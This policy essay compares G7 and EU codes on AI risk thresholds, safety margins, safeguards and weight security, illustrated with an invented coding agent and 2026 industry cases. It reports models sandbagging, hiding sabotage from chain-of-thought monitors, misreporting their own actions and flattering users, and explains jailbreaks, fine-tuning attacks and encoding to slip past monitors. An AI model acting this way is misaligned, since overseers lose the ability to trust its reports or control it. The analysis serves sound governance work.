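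CNBC reports that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, shortly after it had dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and accuses the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator learns much of what matters by talking to staff, so a contract that grants access to documents will not help much if employees are afraid to speak.

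By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Signatories of the EU Code have already promised external tests of their models before release, subject to the two exceptions, but they have not promised to let anyone observe how they train them.

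## Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

After a company has tested a model and estimated its risks, someone still has to decide whether the risks are low enough to release it. The two codes differ more on this step than on any other. The G7 Code states a standard without a way to apply it, while the EU Code requires a written method and lets signatories go ahead only if the risks are acceptable under that method.

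The G7 Code uses two standards. Under Action 1, testing and mitigation should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The preamble lists ways of developing or deploying AI that are "not acceptable", such as those that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. But a substantial risk can still be reasonable if the benefits are large enough. A model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software could help criminals as well as the hospitals' own engineers, and the G7 accepts that such abilities "might be appropriate to include in a system". Under the Code, one developer could justify withholding that model because the risk is substantial, while another could justify selling it because the risk is reasonable.

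The G7 Code comes closest to addressing release decisions in Action 3, on public reporting. Under this action, developers should publish the results of red-teaming done to assess whether a system was fit to leave the development stage. The Code does not specify which results would make a system unfit, or who should decide.

### Criteria, tiers and the decision

Under Commitment 4 of the EU Code, a signatory explains in its Framework how it will decide whether risks are acceptable and why that method is good enough. It then applies the method to each systemic risk it has identified and to the overall risk.

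For each risk, the company normally defines systemic risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for them:

- The company must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.
- The tiers must be measurable.
- The model must not yet have reached at least one of them.

Because of the last condition, a company whose model passes its highest tier has to define a new one, so it always has a limit ahead to prepare for. METR notes in its template that a developer whose models have already reached the sample tier for biological weapons needs a second tier above it.

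When a risk reaches a tier, the company needs the safeguards it has assigned to that tier, and the risk may still be acceptable once they are in place.

A company may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless it is one of the four specified risks. A signatory therefore has to find a measurable tier for harmful manipulation, however hard that is. The invented company could use the exception for the risk of shared faults in its coding agent's work, because that risk depends mostly on how many customers use the agent and how far they trust it. The company might set a limit of 50 organisations taken offline by any single fault. In its example, the same mistake reached 1,000 organisations. If each organisation had an engineer review the code, and the engineers caught 95 per cent of these mistakes, 50 organisations would still lose service, which only just meets the limit. If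 they caught 90 per cent, 100 organisations would lose service.

The EU Code has no formula for overall risk. Suppose a company judges that each of its five systemic risks has a 1 per cent chance of causing a major disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99^5). The company could reasonably accept each risk on its own but reject the combined risk. Risks can also make each other worse. An agent that is good at breaking into servers is more dangerous if it also tends to ignore its instructions, because it could then attack someone without any criminal asking it to.

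Commitment 4 also does not address whether a company may count a model's benefits in its favour. A company that wants to count them would have to include this in its criteria and defend it.

### The safety margin

A company must not compare a raw test result with a tier. It has to add a safety margin, which must take account of uncertainty in three areas:

- **The sources of the risk**, for instance because a model may become more capable after the assessment.
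- **The assessment itself**, for instance because testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before.
- **The safeguards**, which people may get round or switch off, and which the model itself might subvert.

The EU Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but does not specify its size. The invented company's coding agent shows how much the size matters.

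The company tests the agent on 200 hacking tasks of varying difficulty. It has chosen them so that a model at its cyber tier, which can solve eight-hour challenges half the time, would score about 75 per cent on the whole set. The agent scores 62 per cent. The company then adds up its allowances, all of them invented:

| Reason for the allowance | Points |
|---|---|
| Chance: with only 200 tasks, the true score could easily be 7 points higher | 7 |
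| Weak elicitation: outsiders got 5 points more than the company from its previous, smaller model | 5 |
| Later gains: customers will probably find better prompts and tools before the next assessment | 3 |
| Total | 15 |

With this margin, the score counts as 77 per cent. The agent has reached the tier, so the company must apply the tier's safeguards, such as identity checks for customers who want the advanced cyber functions.

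The head of product, who wants to launch on time, might argue that the three errors are unlikely to all reach their full size at once. Engineers often combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For 7, 5 and 3 the result is 9.1, which she rounds up to 10 to be safe. The score now counts as 72 per cent, which puts the agent below the tier, so customers need no identity checks.

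Her method is respectable but wrong for this case. It suits errors that are as likely to raise a result as to lower it, and only the first allowance, for chance, covers errors like that. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and customers' later improvements make it more capable still. The company should therefore add the allowances for those two in full, which gives 8 points, and then add 7 for chance.

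She could also propose 10 points without giving any calculation. The company must describe in its Framework how it will use its tiers, and must later give the AI Office details of the margin, but no provision expressly requires it to set the margin before it sees the score. A careful company would do so anyway. In this case, a margin of 13 points or more puts the agent in the tier and delays the launch, and people who know this when they choose the margin will tend to settle on 12 or fewer.

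The 15 points also leave out the third area, because a test of what the agent can do does not show whether a safeguard will hold. The company needs to allow for that separately in its estimate of harm. In the hospital example, a new safeguard reduced the extra harm from EUR 50 million a year to EUR 12 million. If criminals found ways round it that halved its effect on their chance of building a working attack, the figure would be EUR 31 million. The company should ask whether it would still accept the risk at that level.

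### What must follow a negative result

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, signatories must restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. They must then add safety or security measures and repeat the full assessment before proceeding.

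For the invented company, the simplest restriction is to sell two versions. General customers would get an agent that refuses advanced hacking tasks, while security firms that pass an identity check would get the full version. The company would have to test whether the general version refuses those tasks, so it would be unlikely to launch on 15 March if it learned of the problem in the second week of March.

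If the invented company copied METR's rule that security must improve before a model reaches the cyber tier, but didn't apply its margin until the agent was finished, it might find that it had already broken its own Framework. It would have avoided this by adding the margin to its lighter tests during training, when there was still time to improve security.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do with several models that approached or passed its limits. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels that work much like the EU Code's tiers. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical", the level above "High", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

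On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused any internal work on the model that was not yet being done under stricter security rules. This had the same effect as a safety margin, because OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do before it had proof.

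OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a test of its Astra model on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While attacking these known flaws, Astra also found and used two that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level.

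OpenAI released the model two days later, having decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for specialists built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that only vetted customers could use it. Both releases fit the pattern of Commitment 4, in which a model reaches a tier and the company adds safeguards and restricts access before going ahead.

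It is harder to judge whether OpenAI allowed enough for safeguards that fail. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has other defences, including filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, so the real figure should be much lower.

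Another safeguard, monitoring Astra's chain of thought for signs that the model is about to do something unauthorised, has a known weakness. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI says that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The disclosure is commendably frank, but OpenAI does not explain in either document how much it allowed for this weakness. A signatory's report to the AI Office must include this.

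Astra's rating also means that OpenAI, as a signatory of the EU Code, now needs a cyber tier above Critical, unless it uses different tiers for the Code. Critical was the highest level in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in 2025.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of its own actions.

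Both faults are tendencies. Capability tiers alone would not have caught them, because a model can reach the same tier as its predecessor and be much less trustworthy. Samwald and colleagues allow companies to include tendencies in their tiers but do not require it. GPT-6.1 Astra is a good argument for including them, at least for loss of control.

OpenAI apparently postponed the model to gain more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company gave this reason in its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the day before.

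OpenAI's report on that successor, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), makes the bar harder to understand. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. The omissions resemble one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have had a much milder form of this fault, and OpenAI added safeguards. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the bar, because there is no published number for it.

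### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

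The cautious phrase "treats as having" means that Anthropic can apply the protections without proving that a model would help someone make a known weapon. For CB-2 it has to reach a firmer conclusion, and the evidence is harder to get because no company can have people build a new biological weapon to test whether a model helps to design one. An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the public evidence behind the same finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, and drew attention to how much the finding depends on labour-intensive studies with human participants. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

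An article on gentic.news argues that such gaps bias the result towards "not crossed", and proposes warning levels between the two thresholds. The argument is sound, because if a company declares a threshold crossed only when it has positive evidence, poor tests will leave a model classified as below the threshold. But the bias does less harm if the company acts before it is sure. The same article notes that Anthropic introduced protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, even though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

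The wording of CB-2 has also changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies, reports that the threshold used to concern help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Now a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on an ordinary reading it raises the threshold, since a model could be very useful to a competent team without replacing the best specialists. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but still placed it below CB-2, a finding that is easier to defend under the new wording than under the old.

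Like OpenAI, Anthropic controls risk partly by deciding who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Going ahead when a rival is close

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Before then, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

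Under the new policy, Anthropic relies less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an assessment of its overall risk, according to a reader's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*. Anthropic publishes these assessments in Risk Reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months.

There is a serious case for the change. If a careful company stops while others continue, the most dangerous models may come from the companies that care least about safety, and the careful company will have lost its influence over them. But Anthropic has signed the EU Code, and Measure 4.2 has no exception for a company with a close rival. If Anthropic found the risks of its next model unacceptable while a competitor was two months behind, the EU Code would not let it continue, even though its own policy might.

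The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because withdrawing a promise to pause does not commit Anthropic to continuing. It can comply with both by stopping whenever the EU Code requires it. It could also try to remove the conflict by writing its rivals' behaviour into its criteria, so that a risk counts as acceptable if someone else is about to create the same risk anyway. However, the AI Office has largely ruled this out by limiting "marginal risk" clauses to exceptional circumstances.

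The EU Code is a weaker substitute for the old pledge during training than at release. Measure 4.2 covers development and internal use as well as sale, but it is disputed whether the AI Act itself applies to a model before it reaches the market. A signatory that kept training a model it had judged too risky would break its promise under the EU Code, but the AI Office might struggle to show that it had broken the law.

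That gap may soon become important. Exame, citing Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic expect some of their new models never to reach the public because the models are more capable and harder to control. A signatory that kept such models in-house, which is one option under discussion, would still have to find the risks of using them acceptable. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not eliminate the risks. It also said that it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety, so the company does still pause in practice.

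### Who should set the limits

Critics dislike that, in all these decisions, the company that wants to sell the model also decided how much risk was too much. The company can also change that limit later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework just after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but OpenAI could also loosen its limits when a model comes close to them.

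In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that decision. His objection applies even when the company decides well, because people who might suffer from a release have no say in it, and next time the company may be short of money or behind a rival.

Defenders of the EU Code can reply that a signatory's decision to accept risks is not final. Before release, a company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including its safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The Office can challenge any of this. Because following the EU Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, the Office can find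 a company's criteria too lax even if the company applied them faithfully. If the invented company chose the 10-point margin, the Office could ask why it had treated weak elicitation as a random error.

This is a good reply, but it depends on an official noticing the problem, often at about the time of the release. The AI Office is at least best placed to spot companies that set different limits for the same danger, since it receives every signatory's justifications.

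In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts of the EU Code, supports requiring companies to define tiers before a release decision, because it leaves them less room to improvise. He also thinks that limits set by regulators would be more consistent, though hard to define for every risk while the methods are so new. He sees aviation as a model for the future. The American regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, so a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year should have, on average, fewer than one such accident every 20 years.

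In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare limits on what a model can do with limits on the harm it may cause, such as a maximum increase in the chance of a costly cyber-attack. They consider limits on harm more principled but harder to check reliably, so they recommend that companies first decide how much harm is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limits on harm. Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the EU Code, which likewise bases its tiers on capabilities and lets companies add estimates of risk.

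A regulator that set a limit on harm would also have to specify which point in a company's range of estimates must fall within it. Suppose the AI Office allowed a model to cause at most EUR 100 million of extra harm a year through attacks on hospitals. The invented company's central estimate for its coding agent is EUR 50 million, which is within the limit, but its range runs from EUR 10 million to EUR 200 million. Aircraft engineers can narrow such a range by testing parts for thousands of hours and studying decades of accidents, but the company has no comparable evidence. If the AI Office set only the limit, the company could decide whether its own model passed by choosing which point in the range to use.

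## Putting safety and security measures in place

A company that finds a risk unacceptable has to make changes before going ahead. Safety measures affect what the model will do and for whom, while security measures protect the model from theft, leaks and tampering.

Safety and security measures depend on each other. If the invented company runs its coding agent only on its own servers, every customer has to pass its identity checks and filters. But a thief who copied the model's parameters (its weights) could run the agent elsewhere without those checks or filters.

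### What the two codes ask for on safety

Under Action 1, the G7 asks organisations to implement "appropriate mitigation" for the risks and vulnerabilities they identify. Organisations also commit to working with others across sectors to assess and adopt mitigation measures. Action 1 gives no examples of safety measures, and the only standard for how well they must work is the general aim of avoiding "unreasonable risks".

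In Commitment 5 of the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues give eight examples:

1. Filtering and cleaning the training data.
2. Monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out.
3. Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.
4. Staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users.
5. Offering tools that help other people to reduce the risks.
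6. Techniques that give strong, quantified guarantees about the model's behaviour.
7. Techniques that make it safer for many AI agents to interact, such as ways of identifying each agent.
8. Other emerging measures, such as defences against a model that tries to undermine its safeguards.

A signatory can use measures from this list or others, but they must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit the way it releases the model. Adversarial pressure includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse) and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model until it stops refusing. The EU Code gives no figure for how robust is sufficient, so each signatory has to work one out from its own scenarios and risk limits.

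Some of the examples are much closer to practical use than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, almost all developers of the best models train them against simulated attacks. They have made little use of formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that software behaves as specified. The sixth example is therefore more of a research goal than a measure the invented company could adopt before its launch.

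### How the common measures work

**Data filtering** removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak cannot extract it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. Several teams substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks by filtering their training data, but one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than filtering out examples of simple tendencies, such as toxic language. The EU Code's only example of data to filter, however, is material that might teach a model bad tendencies.

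One method of filtering training data took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. A company may discover filtering mistakes only at the end of a long training run, and a model with internet access could look up some of what it never learned. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

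**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model still has the knowledge, however, so a user may be able to get it by telling a convincing false story. Training the model to refuse more often would make such stories less effective, but the model would also refuse more honest customers, such as a hospital engineer checking her own network.

**Input and output filters** are separate programs that read each request and each answer and stop the dangerous ones. A company can update them without retraining the model. Their main difficulty is that dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the coding agent receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of the others will catch 950 malicious requests a day and miss 50. It will also block about 50,000 innocent requests,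 so only about one blocked request in 54 is malicious. Criminals can also evade filters by splitting an attack into pieces that each look harmless.

**Staged access** limits who can try to misuse the model. The company might begin with a few vetted customers and admit more as it learns how they use the model. This doesn't stop someone from using a vetted customer's leaked password, and it can exclude people with good reasons to use the model. A small hospital with no security department may find it harder to pass the vetting than a large security firm.

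Because each of these measures has gaps, companies increasingly combine them, a strategy known as defence in depth. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if the same attacks get past all three layers, one in ten gets through. An attacker can do this, for example, by writing in a code that a capable model can decode but a weaker monitoring program cannot.

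### What tests and experts have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains some of the best public evidence on safeguards. The institute posed as an attacker and tried to make models answer requests that their developers forbid. In every system it tested, it found "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of malicious request. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

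The effort needed to get past safeguards varied widely. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and over 7 hours to get past the second's. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, but the expert had to devise a new attack for the second model. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

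Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and the institute usually found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to bypass. It suggests that a company can block requests more freely when few people have an innocent reason to make them. The invented company will find blocking harder, because programmers routinely ask about security flaws for innocent reasons.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer put into them. This is a good argument for a rule like Commitment 5, which can make companies put in more effort.

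The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so the exact hours are out of date, but the broader finding has held up better. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also helped draft the EU Code, found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The February 2026 edition reported progress with layered safeguards but found that attackers' success rate was still high.

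Before such tests were common, researchers relied more on expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 51 to 84 per cent agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective. More agreed on reporting incidents and sharing security information (70 to 91 per cent) and on outside audits before release (62 to 87 per cent).

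Filtering is the only one of the survey's eight priority measures that directly restricts what a model does for its users. The others mostly help people find a problem or make someone act on it. The experts were asked to assume, generously, that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent regulators. Only about 8 per cent of them worked in industry. The survey is a useful record of what experts expected in 2024, but it cannot show whether a particular filter works.

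Even a safeguard that eventually fails can be worth having. The UK institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. If safeguards on the best models hold off most criminals for six months, hospitals can use that time to repair their software.

### Protecting the model from theft and tampering

The G7 is much more specific about security than about safety. Under Action 6, organisations should keep model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release". They should assess cybersecurity risks, protect their servers and datasets, and regularly review their security. They should also have an insider threat detection programme consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

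That comparison with trade secrets gives a company a practical minimum for security, because the company could hardly justify protecting its product plans better than its model weights. But it ties protection to commercial value, and an old model that earns nothing may still be dangerous if malicious actors obtain it.

The EU AI Act covers this subject in only one line, Article 55(1)(d), which requires "adequate" cybersecurity. Recital 115 names accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider. Its list of possible measures closely follows Action 6 and repeats the phrase "operational security measures for information security", so Recital 115, like Recital 110, was probably influenced by the G7.

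Under Commitment 6 of the EU Code, a signatory starts by setting a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its measures must be able to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Samwald and colleagues define the outside attackers quite precisely:

- they are roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
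- they spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation;
- they already have major infrastructure for cyber-attacks, but no access to the company.

This is a much stronger opponent than the expert in the British jailbreak test. Ten people working 160 hours a month for three months put in 4,800 hours, while the expert spent a little over seven.

Even so, EUR 1 million is a small budget for stealing a model that cost tens of millions to train, and a rival or a government might spend more. The same budget also buys more as AI agents take over some of the work of human hackers. The EU Code does not name states as a threat or set a minimum level of protection against them, but it requires the company to consider what its models can do now and are likely to do later. A company whose agent had reached its cyber tier would find it hard to argue that no government would be interested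 in stealing it.

### From encryption to outside review

Appendix 4 of the EU Code lists the security measures in five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filters, rules for portable storage devices, regular software updates |
| Protecting the weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
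| Controlling access through software | Approval only for people and programs that need access, security reviews of code, limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Checking that it all works | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that responds to alerts, outside reviews |

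A company may replace a listed measure if it achieves the same objective in another way. It may also introduce the measures in stages as its model becomes more capable.

Encrypting a model's weights makes a stolen copy useless without the key. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to use at least 256-bit security and to store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, so companies should decrypt them only into temporary memory and, where appropriate, use hardware that shields them while the model is running.

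Limiting how fast data can leave is a simpler and effective defense against theft. The coding agent has 400 billion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours. At one megabyte per second, it would take more than nine days, giving the security team far more time to notice. The thief could shorten this by compressing the file, so the company should not count on having the full nine days.

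Companies must check who has access at least every six months, which is rather infrequent for a fast-growing company. An engineer who changed teams the day after a review might keep her access for almost six months. The invented company would do better to remove access automatically whenever someone changes roles.

The EU Code's definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as people. A model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the training of its successor. Background checks can't screen a model, and a coding agent is hard to isolate because it needs access to real code to be useful. The company should give the agent its own login, with fewer permissions than the engineer it works for, and include it in access reviews. If the agent used an engineer's login, the logs would not show which of them had copied a file.

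The rules on outside security review are weaker than those on outside model testing. A signatory needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is "inadequate", and the company itself makes that judgement first. A team that has missed a serious weakness may well believe its expertise is adequate. The invented company should pay for an outside review in any case, especially as this is its first model of this class.

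### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Under Commitment 6, a signatory has to secure a model only until its weights are public or the signatory has securely deleted them. A model is also exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights.

Both rules are sensible because nobody needs to steal a model they can download for free, and few would risk stealing a worse one. The exemption also spares smaller developers the high cost of strong security. Publishing weights has benefits too. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

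The exemption for weaker models still goes too far, because Commitment 6 also covers sabotage. If an insider planted a hidden fault in a commercial model, the customers who relied on it would suffer even if a better model were available for free. The word "inferior" is also too simple, because a model could be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at hacking. The company should not treat such a model as exempt.

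A company could also gain the exemption quite soon after a release. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If the coding agent were among the best models when it came out in March 2027, a gap of that length would make it exempt starting sometime between July and November. The open model that overtook it could come from a company that had never signed the EU Code. But Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption and still binds signatories, so the invented company would be taking a risk if it removed its security measures as soon as a better open model appeared.

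Commitment 5 on safety has no exemption for models with public weights, though it is much harder for their developers to meet. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters or train it to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already trained thousands of text models this way. The developer also cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

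According to Casper and colleagues, enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, urges developers to build safeguards into the model itself but acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage. Data filtering is the most promising of these methods, because the model learns less about dangerous subjects, which leaves less for retraining to recover.

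A signatory's measures must suit the way it releases a model, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights should assess the risks as if users had removed every safeguard that can be removed. On that reading, the EU Code has light requirements for protecting weights that are already public but strict ones for deciding to publish them. A company could first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if the risks still look acceptable.

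### Measures for the coding agent

The coding agent has reached the fictional company's cyber tier once the safety margin is included. The company decides to keep the weights private and sell two versions, a general one and a full one for vetted security firms. It chooses its measures by going through the hospital scenario and asking where each measure could interrupt the attack.

| Point in the attack | Measure | Evidence that it works |
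|---|---|---|
| The criminals claim to be checking their own software | The general version refuses to attack software unless the customer proves control of it | Outside testers try false stories for several weeks |
| The agent writes a program to exploit a flaw | A filter blocks working attack code in the general version | Testers attempt the same tasks with both versions |
| The criminals run 200 copies | New accounts can run at most ten copies, and staff get an alert when accounts behave alike | Testers open linked accounts and try to reach 200 copies |
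| Someone steals the weights to avoid all of this | Encryption, slow data transfer and separate logins for agents | A hired team tries to copy a dummy file of 800 gigabytes |

Limiting the number of copies each account can run is inexpensive and easily overlooked. With a limit of 10, five criminals with one account each could run 50 copies instead of 200. To run 200, they would need 20 accounts, and each extra false identity would give the company another chance to notice them.

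The company also gives the makers of hospital software early access to the full version so they can find and fix flaws before the general launch. Data filtering can no longer limit the agent's hacking skills, because training is over. The company could have used it earlier to remove specialised material on dangerous viruses, which a programming tool hardly needs.

Samwald and colleagues ask companies to consider evidence of how far their safeguards work as planned, how far people have managed to get round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The company can check the first of these by testing its earlier estimate that a safeguard would cut the chance of building a working attack from 37.5 to 28 per cent. It would need about 380 trials with the safeguard and 380 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

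Results from attempts to get round the safeguards are harder to interpret. If testers try 300 false stories and the agent refuses every time, the result is good but still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, criminals who made 2,000 attempts would succeed about 20 times. The company therefore also needs to show that it suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. It should also record how many hours the best testers needed to break through, because a fixed list of stories is weak evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who learns from each refusal.

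The third point matters because once a jailbreak is public, a novice may be able to copy in ten minutes what took an expert seven hours to invent. The company should repeat its tests whenever someone publishes a new method, and decide in advance which test result would make it stop offering the general version to new customers until it has a fix.

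## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

Before release, testers try a few hundred tasks and false stories on the invented company's coding agent. Once released, the agent may receive 10 million requests a day, and some customers will find uses and weaknesses that no tester thought of. Both codes therefore ask developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to report any harm it causes.

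Under Action 2, the G7 asks organisations to monitor deployed systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and to act on what they find. It encourages them to consider bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, and to keep records of reported incidents. Under Action 4, organisations should "work towards" sharing information with each other and with governments, civil society and academia. The information to be shared, "as appropriate", includes evaluation results and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

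Action 4 is broader than the EU duty in one respect, because it covers failed attempts to circumvent safeguards. But it doesn't specify whom a developer should notify after an accident, or how soon. A developer could brief a few other companies a year later and still claim to have worked towards responsible sharing.

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office but sets no deadline in days. Commitment 9 of the EU Code sets specific deadlines, and Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release.

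| Question | G7 Code | Article 55(1)(c) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer watch for? | Vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, and anything that could make a risk unacceptable |
| Who gets the report? | Other developers, authorities and the public, with no body named | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
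| By when? | No deadline | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
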